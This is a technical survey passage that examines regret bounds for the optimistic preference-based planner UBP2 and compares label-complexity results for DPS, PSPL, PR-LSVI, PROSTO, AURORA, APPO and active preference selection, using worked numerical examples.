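$$R_N \le O\Big(H^3\sqrt N\,\big(\Gamma_{d,N}^{3/2}+\Gamma_{r,N}^{3/2}\big)\Big)$$

$\Gamma_d$ and $\Gamma_r$ are the information gains for the dynamics and reward kernels, and the $O$ hides constant factors. If the information gains stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on average regret. But they grow with the number of episodes, so the theorem is useful only if they grow slowly enough for the bound on average regret to keep falling.

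The infinite-horizon theorem covers the full discounted return and the full planning score:

$$R_{\gamma,N} \le O\Big(H^3\sqrt N\,\big(\Gamma_{d,N\log N}^{3/2}+\Gamma_{r,N\log N}^{3/2}\big)+e_{q,N}\Big),\qquad e_{q,N}=\sum_{n=1}^N \epsilon_{q,n}$$

where $\epsilon_{q,n}$ is the largest error that the value estimate makes anywhere in episode $n$, relative to the learned reward and dynamics. Nabail and colleagues define $H$ here as the planning horizon, but their proof does not produce the factor $H^3$. It produces powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that come to roughly a cube. With $\gamma=0.99$ that cube is a million, whereas $7^3$ is 343, so one shouldn't read the theorem as evidence that shorter plans lead to lower regret.

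### From confidence bands to regret

The proof starts from confidence bands. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every state, every action and every episode at once:

$$|r-\mu_r|\le\beta_r\,\sigma_r,\qquad |p_j-\mu_{d,j}|\le\beta_d\,\sigma_{d,j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the Gaussian processes' predictions and uncertainties, and $j$ indexes the components of the state. Nabail and colleagues quote a known formula for the width, $\beta = B+\rho\sqrt{2(\Gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta))}$, where $\rho$ is the noise scale. With $B=2$, $\rho=0.3$, $\Gamma=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the band extends 3.6 standard deviations to each side. The width grows roughly as $\sqrt\Gamma$.

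Next, the proof turns errors in single predictions into an error in return. Imagine running one policy in the learned model and replacing the model with the real world one step at a time. At the step where the replacement happens, the drawer may end up in two slightly different places, and the effect on the remaining return is at most proportional to the uncertainty there. Adding up all the replacements gives

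$$|\eta(\pi,p)-\eta(\pi,\mu_d)|\le\lambda\,\Sigma_d(\pi),\qquad \Sigma_d(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|\sigma_d(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]$$

where $\eta(\pi,p)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$, and $\lambda$ is proportional to $\beta_d$. The inequality holds whether one sums the uncertainty along the imagined path or along the real one.

With large enough weights on the bonuses, the planning score of every policy is therefore at least its true return, up to a term $\gamma^H\epsilon_{q,n}$ for error in the value estimate. This is because the return in the model plus $\lambda\Sigma_d$ is at least the true return, and adding $\beta_r\sigma_r$ at each step covers the error in the predicted reward.

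This limits the regret of a single episode. Suppose plan B, hooking the handle, has a score of 9.4 and the planner chooses it. No policy has a higher score, so no policy can earn more than 9.4. If the best policy earns 9.0 and plan B turns out to earn 7.0, the regret is 2.0, which is less than the gap of 2.4 between plan B's score and its return. That gap consists of bonuses and model errors, and uncertainty limits both. A plan can only disappoint badly if it passes through uncertain states, and there the arm collects the data that its dynamics model lacks. With weights $a$ on reward uncertainty and $b$ on dynamics uncertainty, the finite-horizon version reads

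$$\text{regret of episode } n\le(b^2+2b)\,\Sigma_d(\pi_n)+(a^2+a)\,\Sigma_r(\pi_n)$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the same sum for the reward and both sums run along the real path. The squares arise because the planner adds up bonuses along the imagined path. To move to the real path, the proof treats the bonus as if it were a reward and applies the inequality for model error a second time. Nabail and colleagues make a slip here. They limit the shift in the reward bonus by reward uncertainty, although the lemma they cite gives dynamics uncertainty. Correcting this replaces $a^2\Sigma_r$ with $ab\,\Sigma_d$ and leaves the final rate unchanged.

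The last step is to sum over episodes. Each visit to an uncertain place reduces the uncertainty there. If the arm repeats one pull ten times under the kernel above, the variances before each reading are 1, 0.09, 0.05 and so on, and they sum to 1.27 instead of 10. In general, the variances along the real paths sum to at most a multiple of $\Gamma$, so the standard deviations sum to at most a multiple of $\sqrt{N\Gamma}$. The squared weights contribute another factor of $\Gamma$, which gives $\Gamma^{3/2}\sqrt N$.

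In the infinite-horizon version, the agent cannot observe what would have happened after an episode ends. Sukhija and colleagues solve this by letting episode $n$ last $\ln n/\ln(1/\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 458 steps for episode 100 and 687 for episode 1,000. The unobserved remainder then adds only a multiple of $\log N$ to the summed variances. In the final line of the proof, it becomes a term of order $N\log N$, which must be under the square root because it would otherwise outgrow $N$ and make the bound worthless. The earlier steps do put it there, since they multiply the summed variances by $N/(1-\gamma)$ and then take the square root of the product, so the stated rate holds.

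UBP2, however, ends every episode after the same number of steps, and Nabail and colleagues do not mention the condition on episode length. With a fixed length, the unobserved remainder adds the same amount to the bound for every episode, so the bound becomes linear in $N$. The amount may be small in practice, since steps beyond the 500th carry less than 1% of the total discounted weight when $\gamma=0.99$.

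### What H-UCRL and SOMBRL contributed

H-UCRL stands for Hallucinated Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning. Its planner chooses actions and also chooses, within the confidence band, where each action will lead:

$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu_d(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_d(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),\qquad \eta(s,a)\in[-1,1]^{d_s}$$

Here $d_s$ is the number of values that describe the state, and $\eta$ is an imaginary control, not a return. An ordinary planner can handle this because choosing the luckiest outcome in the band becomes part of the same optimisation. The search is larger, however. For an arm with 4 action values and 39 state values, the planner chooses 43 numbers per step instead of 4.

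Curi and colleagues bounded the regret for any calibrated model in terms of the largest total variance the model could have at the visited points. They then bounded that total for Gaussian processes by the information gain. UBP2's proof cites their lemma for its own summation. But the regret bound of Curi and colleagues contains $\beta^H$, which grows exponentially with the episode length $H$. With $\beta=3.6$, this factor is about 7,800 for seven-step episodes and about $10^{278}$ for 500-step episodes.

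SOMBRL drops the imaginary controls and plans with the average prediction of the dynamics, adding a bonus for uncertainty, as UBP2 does. Its regret bound has no exponential factor. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the best earlier bound for Gaussian noise is tighter by a factor of $\sqrt\Gamma$, but the method behind it has to search over plausible dynamics. In their tests with Gaussian processes, on swinging up a pendulum and driving a weak car up a hill, SOMBRL did best, and H-UCRL needed roughly three times as much computing as SOMBRL.

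Most of UBP2's proof follows SOMBRL's, including the inequality for model error and the squared weights. Nabail and colleagues add a learned reward with its own information gain, a terminal value, and an analysis of imperfect planning. Curi and colleagues had already noted that standard techniques would extend their results to unknown rewards, and *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) adapted H-UCRL in practice by learning a reward model alongside the dynamics.

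### Rates for three kernels

How fast regret grows depends on the kernel and on $d$, the number of state and action values combined. The table leaves out the factor $H^3$ and the value error, and the linear and Matérn regret bounds also omit logarithms:

| Kernel | Functions it describes | Information gain | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sums of the inputs | $d\log N$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt N$ |
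| RBF (radial basis function) | Extremely smooth curves | $\log^{d+1}N$ | $\sqrt N\,\log^{3(d+1)/2}N$ |
| Matérn | Curves of smoothness $\nu$ | $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}\log^{2\nu/(2\nu+d)}N$ | $N^{1/2+3d/(2(2\nu+d))}$ |

The smoothness $\nu$ of a Matérn kernel is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function. The Matérn bound is sublinear if its exponent is below 1, which requires $3d<2\nu+d$, or $\nu>d$.

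UBP2's drawer task comes from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its standard version has 39 numbers for the state and 4 for the action, so $d=43$, and the condition $\nu>d$ would require the reward and dynamics to be smooth to roughly the 43rd order. Practitioners often choose $\nu=2.5$, which makes the bound grow as $N^{1.84}$. This bound is uninformative, because rewards are limited and regret can never grow faster than $N$. The real dynamics are even less smooth, since a drawer's motion changes abruptly when the gripper touches the handle. Nabail and colleagues concede that the condition may be too conservative and point to work on function optimisation that achieves sublinear regret for Matérn kernels under broader conditions.

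The RBF bound is sublinear in every dimension, but with $d=43$ it contains $(\log N)^{66}$. Ignoring constants, the RBF bound drops below $N$ only after about $10^{390}$ episodes, and the linear bound after roughly 700 million. A million-step run has 2,000 episodes of 500 steps, so neither bound explains why the arm learns to open the drawer in that time.

These figures treat all 43 numbers as equally relevant. If only eight matter, say the gripper's position, how far the drawer is open and the action, a kernel that uses only those eight would need $\nu>8$, and the RBF bound would drop below $N$ after about $10^{57}$ episodes. The bounds describe the worst function that fits the kernel, and an actual drawer is presumably much easier to learn.

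### Value errors and imperfect planning

The infinite-horizon bound is sublinear only if the sum of the value errors $\epsilon_{q,n}$ grows sublinearly, which Nabail and colleagues assume. If the value estimate is off by 0.5 somewhere in every episode, the errors sum to $0.5N$, which is linear. The errors would have to shrink, for instance as $1/\sqrt n$, but nothing in the training of the value networks ensures this, since the networks' targets shift with every batch of labels. Planning further ahead barely reduces the effect of these errors, because the score multiplies the terminal value by $\gamma^H$, which is 0.93 for a seven-step plan and 0.90 for an eleven-step one.

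The upper bound on return also has to hold for the best policy, so the planner's score would have to account for the return that policy could get after the plan ends. UBP2's value networks estimate only the return of the current learned policy. If that policy cannot yet pull the drawer open, a plan that brings the gripper to the handle may score too low, and the planner may reject it even though the best policy would start that way.

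A further assumption is that disagreement among the value networks is proportional to the accumulated uncertainty of the reward and dynamics models. This is doubtful in UBP2 because the value networks share training targets. The weight on value disagreement has the proportionality constants in its denominator. If the networks agree on a wrong value while the reward and dynamics are still uncertain, their disagreement is zero, and no finite weight on it would make the score an upper bound. The error bound that Nabail and colleagues derive to support the assumption would justify using the accumulated uncertainty itself as the bonus, but not value disagreement.

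The main theorem also assumes a perfect planner, one that always finds the plan with the highest score. In an appendix, Nabail and colleagues work out what happens otherwise. If each search falls short of the best score by up to $\epsilon_p$ and an episode has $T$ steps, the bound increases by

$$N\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_p$$

This is linear in $N$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=500$, a shortfall of 0.01 per search can add 0.99 to the regret in each episode, or nearly 2,000 over 2,000 episodes. An error that shrank as $1/\sqrt n$ would preserve the rate, but they admit that there is generally no reason to expect one with a fixed amount of computation. UBP2's search uses the same number of samples in every episode. They suggest that good starting points could help, but UBP2's learned policy may supply poor ones for finding the best optimistic plan, because it receives no bonus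 for uncertainty.

### Gaussian processes in the proof, neural networks in the code

UBP2 uses ensembles of neural networks, but the proof assumes Gaussian processes. Nabail and colleagues respond that the proof needs only valid confidence bands and total uncertainty that grows slowly over the run. Finite ensembles may lack valid bands, and there is no proof that their total uncertainty grows slowly. Curi and colleagues write that slow growth cannot be proved for models in general, and that the total grows linearly with the number of episodes for a model that never generalises. The proof also measures reward uncertainty by a standard deviation, whereas UBP2 uses a divergence that gives little indication of how large an error could be.

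The weights on the bonuses differ too. For Gaussian noise, the proof requires a weight on dynamics uncertainty of

$$\lambda=C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta_d}{\sigma}$$

where $C$ is the larger of the maximum reward per step and the limit on the model's uncertainty. With $C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, 39 state values, $\beta_d=3.6$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the weight is about 8,600. In the earlier comparison of two plans for the drawer, a shared weight of 0.375 was already enough to change the planner's choice. At 8,600, the planner would pay almost no attention to predicted reward until the dynamics were nearly certain. UBP2 tunes its weights by a rule that does not aim at this value, and Sukhija and colleagues likewise treat the weight as a setting to tune.

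The noise $\sigma$ is in the denominator because a slightly wrong prediction changes the expected return less when the drawer's motion is already random. As the simulator's randomness approaches zero, the required weight grows without limit. Nabail and colleagues give a second version of the theorem that avoids this problem and also covers other kinds of noise. It requires $\gamma L_g(1+L_\pi)<1$, where $L_g$ is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can magnify a small difference, and $L_\pi$ is how strongly the policy's actions respond to the state. An object that stays where it is put already gives $L_g\ge1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_\pi$ must then be about 0.01 or less, so the arm could hardly react to where the handle is.

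Optimistic planning can work well outside the conditions of the proofs. Curi and colleagues tested it on a pendulum task that gives a reward only when the pendulum is upright and penalizes effort. Without the penalty, every method learned to swing the pendulum up. At the highest penalty, only the optimistic method, H-UCRL, learned to do so, with both neural ensembles and Gaussian processes. Optimism made no difference on two arm tasks with smooth rewards, reaching and pushing. Sukhija and colleagues trained a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking spot, with a reward only near the goal. The optimistic version learned this in 20 episodes, while the version without a bonus succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay put. The reward was known in all these tests, so they support optimism about the dynamics but not about a reward learned from comparisons.

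### Labels do not appear in the bound

The most serious gap is that the proof assumes the agent learns the reward in the same way as the dynamics, by regression from noisy readings at the states it visits. In the drawer task the planner controls the arm for 500,000 steps, so the analysis assumes 500,000 readings of the reward. The agent actually gets 5,000 answers from the judge, each about the difference between two ten-step reward totals.

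Suppose the judge stops giving feedback after the first batch. The arm keeps moving, so $N$ and $\Gamma_r$ grow as before and the formula for the bound does not change. But the reward model gets no new data, and if it overrates yanking the handle, the arm can incur the same regret in every episode. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes a reward model whose uncertainty shrinks with every episode while its confidence band stays valid.

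The label budget also limits the number of episodes $N$, because UBP2's planner stops when the labels run out. With 500-step episodes, this happens after about 1,000 episodes on the drawer task and about 210 on the door-closing task, whereas a sublinear rate describes how regret grows as $N$ increases indefinitely. The theorem does not cover the learned policy that acts after the planner stops.

Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made the role of preference learning more explicit, but reply that their result isolates planning and holds under general uncertainty about the reward. Including the error from preference learning would require further assumptions about the reward model and how fast it converges. They cite work that includes this error by assuming a linear reward (a weighted sum of known features), but they consider that assumption too restrictive.

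UBP2's proof limits how much return the planner loses, assuming that the reward model's confidence band is valid and shrinks fast enough. Dividing the problem this way is reasonable, but it leaves unproven the part that depends on the judge's answers. The proof never uses UBP2's rule for selecting queries, so the regret bound would be the same for an agent that showed the judge the same pair 5,000 times.

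## How many human answers does the theory say are needed?

Some theorems, unlike UBP2's regret bound, account for the judge's answers, because the agent they describe learns the reward only from comparisons. They cover simpler problems than the drawer, and most assume either finitely many states or a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In their rates, $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

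### A label for every pair of trajectories

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) gave what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for PbRL. Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), keeps separate probability distributions over rewards and dynamics. In each round, it uses Thompson sampling to draw two pairs of reward function and dynamics model, then plans a policy for each pair. It runs each policy once and asks the judge to compare the two trajectories. While the agent knows little, the draws and the resulting policies differ widely. As the distributions narrow, both policies approach the best one, so exploration fades without an exploration bonus.

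To work out which steps led to the judge's preference, DPS counts how often each trajectory visits each combination of state and action, and fits a linear regression to the differences. If the agent grips once and pulls three times in one trajectory, and grips once and hovers three times in the other, the grips cancel, so the answer is evidence about pulling versus hovering but not about gripping. The agent is scored on everything it does in both trajectories but learns only from the difference between them. Standard proofs for linear rewards don't allow for this.

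Novoseller and colleagues therefore bound the *information ratio*, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information the round gives about which policy is best. If this ratio stays below a constant, the agent can't keep losing return without learning, and there is only so much to learn. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, the expected regret of both policies together approaches the rate

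$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

The rate holds only in the limit, because the proof requires a converged dynamics model. If the dynamics were known, the rate would hold at any time. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a linear one, in which the probability of an answer changes in proportion to the difference in return.

RiverSwim, one of the test problems, has six states and two actions. If the limiting rate applied from the start, an agent with 20-step episodes would need about 400,000 labels before the bound on its average loss fell to a tenth of the largest possible difference in return. This figure is the worst case for any problem of that size, and RiverSwim itself may need far fewer labels.

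Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use nearly the same loop in an algorithm called PSPL, but they bound *simple regret*, the expected loss of the policy that the agent outputs at the end. This is the more natural measure when a robot practises in a laboratory and only its final policy goes into service. After $K$ comparisons on episodes of $H$ steps, it is at most

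$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}}\right)$$

Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return therefore takes on the order of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With six states, two actions, 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, getting within 2 points of the best return takes about 144,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

PSPL can also start from a set of older comparisons, and its full bound shrinks exponentially as that set grows. With 100 old comparisons from a rater who picks the worse trajectory at most 10% of the time, the bound falls by a factor of about 9,000. However, this factor doesn't depend on the number of states, and 100 pairs of trajectories could not cover six million states, so this part of the bound deserves little trust for large problems.

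Exact posterior updates are also difficult, so the practical version of PSPL refits its models to random subsets of the data. It keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds noise from the prior, and treats each fit as one draw from the posterior. These draws work much like the members of an ensemble.

### Random rewards instead of bonuses

UBP2 adds a bonus for reward uncertainty at every step, which can mislead the planner when labels apply to whole trajectories. Suppose the arm gripped as often as it pulled in all the labelled comparisons. The answers may determine the total reward for one grip and one pull, but not how that total divides between them. If each reward alone is uncertain by 0.4, the step-by-step bonuses add 0.8 to a plan with one grip and one pull, although the agent already knows that plan's total reward.

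The correct uncertainty belongs to the trajectory as a whole. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the sum of the features over trajectory $\tau$, and let $\Sigma$ accumulate the feature differences of the pairs that the judge has compared. The uncertainty about a new pair is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\big(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\big)}$$

This is not a sum over steps, so a planner that works backwards one step at a time can't maximise it. The agent also can't compute it in advance, because it doesn't know where its actions will lead.

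*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) avoids the bonus by adding noise to the reward. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one set of reward weights from a normal distribution around its best estimate, with a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, and plans as if these weights were true. In the example, a draw that raises the reward for gripping by 0.4 lowers the reward for pulling by 0.4, so the plan with one grip and one pull keeps its value, while a plan with two grips gains 0.8. Every step still has an ordinary reward, so standard planning works. Some draws give the best policy too low a value, but a fixed share are optimistic enough to drive exploration as a bonus would.

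Wu and Sun's algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in known features. It adds noise to its value estimates to explore the dynamics. Under the Bradley–Terry model it runs in polynomial time, and Wu and Sun present it as the first PbRL algorithm to combine polynomial running time with sublinear worst-case regret. Each query compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous episode's policy. Christiano and colleagues drew both trajectories from the same policy, whose trajectories become more alike as training converges.

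Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, extend random rewards to functions described by a kernel. Their algorithm, PROSTO, draws its reward noise from a Gaussian process, but it uses an ordinary bonus for the dynamics, since the agent observes every transition. In each of $K$ rounds, two policies with independent noise each run once from the same starting state, and the judge compares the results. The regret is the average loss of the two policies:

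$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^*-\tfrac12\big(V^{\pi_k}+V^{\pi'_k}\big)\Big]$$

Here $V$ is expected return from the starting state. UBP2's theorem counts the loss of a single policy per episode, so the two measures are not quite the same. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu$ in dimension $d$, PROSTO's regret grows at most as

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},\qquad b=\frac{2\nu}{d}+1$$

The exponent is below 1 for every positive $\nu$, so the regret is sublinear for all Matérn kernels. With $\nu=2.5$ and $d=5$, $b$ is 2 and the exponent is $1-1/12$, or about 0.92. UBP2's bound for the same kernel grows as $N^{1.25}$, so it doesn't guarantee sublinear regret.

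The main difficulty in the proof is that draws from the Gaussian process are rougher than the functions the kernel allows. The confidence bands for the dynamics must hold for every value function the planner might produce, and rough rewards could make that set too large. Pavlovic and colleagues show that each draw very probably lies close to a smoother function of limited size, and they penalise large reward estimates more strongly in longer runs.

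PROSTO also runs in polynomial time. According to the PROSTO paper, the only earlier algorithm known to have sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels receives numerical rewards and has no known polynomial-time implementation.

An exponent of 0.92 still implies slow learning. The bound on the average loss falls as $K^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many labels. For the drawer task, which has 43 state and action values, the exponent is about 0.997 at the same smoothness, and halving the bound takes roughly $10^{105}$ times as many labels. The theorem shows that the agent eventually learns, but it isn't useful for setting a label budget. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

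### Asking only when the preference is uncertain

DPS, PSPL and PROSTO request a label for every pair of trajectories they generate. PR-LSVI generates a pair in every round but requests a label only if its sampled rewards disagree enough about the difference in return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\Big[\big|\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)-\big(r'(\tau)-r'(\tau')\big)\big|\Big]>\epsilon$$

If one draw puts the practised pull ahead of the hook by 1.2 and another puts the hook ahead by 0.4, the disagreement is 1.6. The agent can estimate the average disagreement over draws by sampling a moderate number of reward functions. OPRIDE's score has the same form, but it uses learned values instead of returns and takes the largest disagreement instead of the average.

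With $d$ features, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ rounds, the theorem gives

$$\text{regret}=\tilde O\big(\epsilon T\sqrt d+\sqrt T\,d^3H^{5/2}g+d^{17/2}H^{11/2}g^3\big),\qquad \text{labels}=\tilde O\big(d^4g^4/\epsilon^2\big)$$

where $g$ measures how hard it is to infer the reward from the answers. The term $\epsilon T\sqrt d$ is the price of the questions the agent skips. Setting $\epsilon=T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2, and keeping only the dependence on $T$, the regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of labels as $T^{2\beta}$. For 10,000 rounds this gives:

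| $\beta$ | Threshold $\epsilon$ | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3/8 | 0.03 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

These numbers describe how the number of labels scales with regret, but not how many labels a particular task would need. Halving the regret takes four times as many labels, and achieving the lowest rate of regret requires a label in almost every round.

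No algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on $T$. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that any algorithm whose expected regret is always of order $T^{1-\beta}$ needs on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ labels on some problem. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be far from optimal.

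The quantity $g$ can be enormous. It is $\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward weights and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in return into probabilities. When one trajectory is much better, the judge almost always prefers it, so the answers hardly show how much better it is. Under Bradley–Terry with rewards between 0 and 1 per step,

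$$\kappa=2+e^{H}+e^{-H}$$

For ten-step trajectories, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The label bound contains $\kappa^2$, so it grows by a factor of nearly 500 million. PROSTO's full bound contains the same factor. For 500-step episodes, $\kappa$ is about $10^{217}$. If all returns lay between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ would be only about 5, but the judge would then prefer the best possible trajectory to the worst just 73% of the time.

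Wu and Sun's other algorithm, PbTS, is closer to a planner that uses ensembles. Like DPS, it samples a dynamics model and a reward function, neither of which has to be linear. It decides whether to ask for a label using the same test as Wu and Sun's first algorithm. The trade-off between regret and the number of labels depends on $T$ in the same way, but the guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from a known prior.

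The number of labels also depends on the *eluder dimension* of the reward class, which is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. Exact sampling from the agent's beliefs is the computational bottleneck. Wu and Sun note that earlier work approximated it by bootstrapping (training models on resampled data), but their theorem doesn't cover that approximation.

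### When the best action stands out

Problems are hardest for these algorithms when two options are almost equally good. If the best action always leads by a clear margin, the agent can eventually stop asking questions. The theory for this case mostly concerns *contextual dueling bandits*. In each round the agent sees a situation, picks two actions, and may ask the judge which is better, but its actions do not affect the next situation. The *gap* $\Delta$ is the smallest lead of the best action over any worse one, across all situations.

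AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, keeps every preference function that remains consistent with the answers so far. For the current situation it lists each action that is best according to at least one of these functions. If only one action remains, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise it picks a pair from the list and requests a label. With $A$ actions and a function class of eluder dimension $D$, the number of labels is at most

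$$\tilde O\big(\min\{T,\ A^3D^2/\Delta^2\}\big)$$

The agent doesn't need the gap's value in advance. If some situations have almost no gap, the theorem still applies, with an extra term for the number of rounds in which they occur.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the dependence on the number of actions for rewards that are linear in $d$ features. Their algorithm, APPO, compares a randomly drawn baseline action with the action that has the highest optimistic estimate. It asks only if the uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold of about $\Delta/\sqrt d$. Below this threshold, the possible error in the estimate is smaller than the gap, so the chosen action must be the best one and the agent loses nothing by not asking. Above it, each answer removes a noticeable part of the uncertainty, which can happen only about $d$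 divided by the squared threshold times. This gives

$$\text{labels}=\tilde O\big(d^2/\Delta^2\big)$$

regardless of the number of rounds.

Suppose eight features describe the reward and the gap is 0.1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the slope factor, the agent needs $64/0.01=6{,}400$ labels, regardless of the number of rounds. With a gap of 0.05, it needs 25,600. For ten actions, an eluder dimension of about 8 and a gap of 0.1, AURORA's gap-dependent term is a thousand times larger, at 6.4 million labels. In a run with fewer rounds than that, AURORA's bound is no tighter than the trivial limit of one query per round.

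The improvement depends on knowing the gap, which APPO uses to set its threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial could use up labels. They also count only the chosen action's regret and leave out the random baseline's, on the grounds that a user offered two responses from a language model takes the better one. A robot arm that had to carry out both actions would keep incurring regret from the random one, so its regret by PROSTO's measure would grow linearly.

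A gap is also unlikely in robotics. A robot arm can pull slightly harder or more gently, and some of these pulls will be almost as good as the best one, so the gap is effectively zero.

Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to multi-step episodes by running a separate copy for each step, which multiplies the label bound by the number of steps. The agent doesn't have to learn the dynamics, because the judge compares single actions by the return that would follow if an expert took over from then on. This is much harder for the judge than comparing two recordings.

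### Does active choice provably beat passive choice?

Using few labels doesn't show that a random choice of questions would have needed more. That takes a lower bound for passive learners, which Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, provide for a one-step problem. Their situations are $N$ prompts to a language model, with two possible responses each. The reward has two features, and the difference in features between the better and the worse response is $(1,0)$ for every prompt except one. For that odd prompt it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true reward weights are

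$$\theta^*=\alpha\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

so the better response leads by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

A passive learner that labels $T$ randomly chosen prompts, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, will probably miss the odd one. If it does, and the judge answers correctly every time, the best fit within the allowed size is $(\alpha,0)$. This fit ranks the responses correctly on every ordinary prompt, but on the odd one it scores the worse response higher by $\alpha/2$. Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\ln(N-1)$, so that the judge errs on one answer in $N$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the learner then has at least a 98% chance of losing 9.2 on the odd prompt.

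The active rule selects the prompt whose two responses differ most in an uncertain direction. After it selects an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt is the most uncertain, so the rule selects that next. The two feature differences point 120 degrees apart, and after two correct answers the best fit lies halfway between them, which is exactly $\theta^*$. On this problem, 100 labels on randomly chosen prompts almost never achieve this.

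The separation holds only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. A passive learner with several times $N$ labels would very probably find the odd prompt too. The separation also depends on measuring loss by the worst prompt alone, as Das and colleagues do. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the passive learner's loss is about 0.0009.

Their general guarantee for active selection, that the worst-prompt loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, doesn't establish the separation either. The bound contains a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, and in this example $\kappa$ is at least about $N$. With 100 labels, the bound is no better than $\sqrt{10{,}000/100}=10$ before other constants, which is more than the passive learner loses. Comparing the two theorems therefore doesn't show the advantage of active selection, which has to be derived from the example directly.

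Zhan and colleagues (2023) instead propose *reward-agnostic* collection, in which the agent gathers its trajectories before it asks for any feedback. This is possible with linear rewards because the information gained from a label depends mostly on the features of the pair, not on the answer. According to Wu and Sun, the method looks for two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that remain uncertain. Like the trajectory-level bonus, this difference isn't a sum over steps, and they see no clear way to compute the best pair of policies even with finitely many states. The method shows that an agent can choose trajectories well before receiving any feedback, but its guarantee doesn't prove that random collection would fail.

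The gap-dependent results have the same limitation. AURORA and APPO can query far less often than a learner that queries in every round, but neither analysis rules out that querying in randomly chosen rounds would work about as well.

None of these works proves that active selection needs fewer labels than passive selection when the planner learns its dynamics. Treating each prompt in Das and colleagues' example as the starting state of a one-step episode would formally make it a reinforcement learning problem, but the dynamics would play no part in it. The lower bound on labels that Wu and Sun use applies to both active and passive algorithms. DPS, PSPL and PROSTO choose their trajectories deliberately but label every pair, and none of the theorems covers a rule like UBP2's, which ranks pairs from stored recordings.

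With constants and logarithms left out, the results compare as follows:

| Result | Setting | Bound on the loss | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS, Novoseller and colleagues | Finite states and actions, linear response curve | Regret $S\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ steps, in the limit | One per pair of episodes | Standard planning |
| PSPL, Agnihotri and colleagues | Finite states and actions, some older comparisons | Simple regret $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$ | $K$ | Exact posterior difficult, approximated by refitting |
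| PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun | Linear reward and dynamics | Regret $T^{1-\beta}$ | $T^{2\beta}$ | Polynomial time under Bradley–Terry |
| PbTS, Wu and Sun | Nonlinear models, known prior | Regret $T^{1-\beta}$, averaged over the prior | $T^{2\beta}$ | Needs posterior sampling |
| PROSTO, Pavlovic and colleagues | Matérn kernels | Regret $K^{0.92}$ for $\nu=2.5$, $d=5$ | $K$ | Polynomial time |
| AURORA, Sekhari and colleagues | One step, finite actions | Regret $\min\{\sqrt{AT},\,A^2D/\Delta\}$ | $\min\{T,\,A^3D^2/\Delta^2\}$ | Must track all consistent functions |
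| APPO, Ji and colleagues | One step, linear reward, known gap | Regret $d^2/\Delta$, for one of the two actions | $d^2/\Delta^2$ | Regression and a search over actions |
| Active selection, Das and colleagues | One step, linear reward | Worst-prompt loss $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ | $T$ | Regression and a search over prompts and pairs |
| Uniform sampling, Das and colleagues | One step, far fewer labels than prompts | Worst-prompt loss at least a constant, on one constructed problem | $T$ | Regression |

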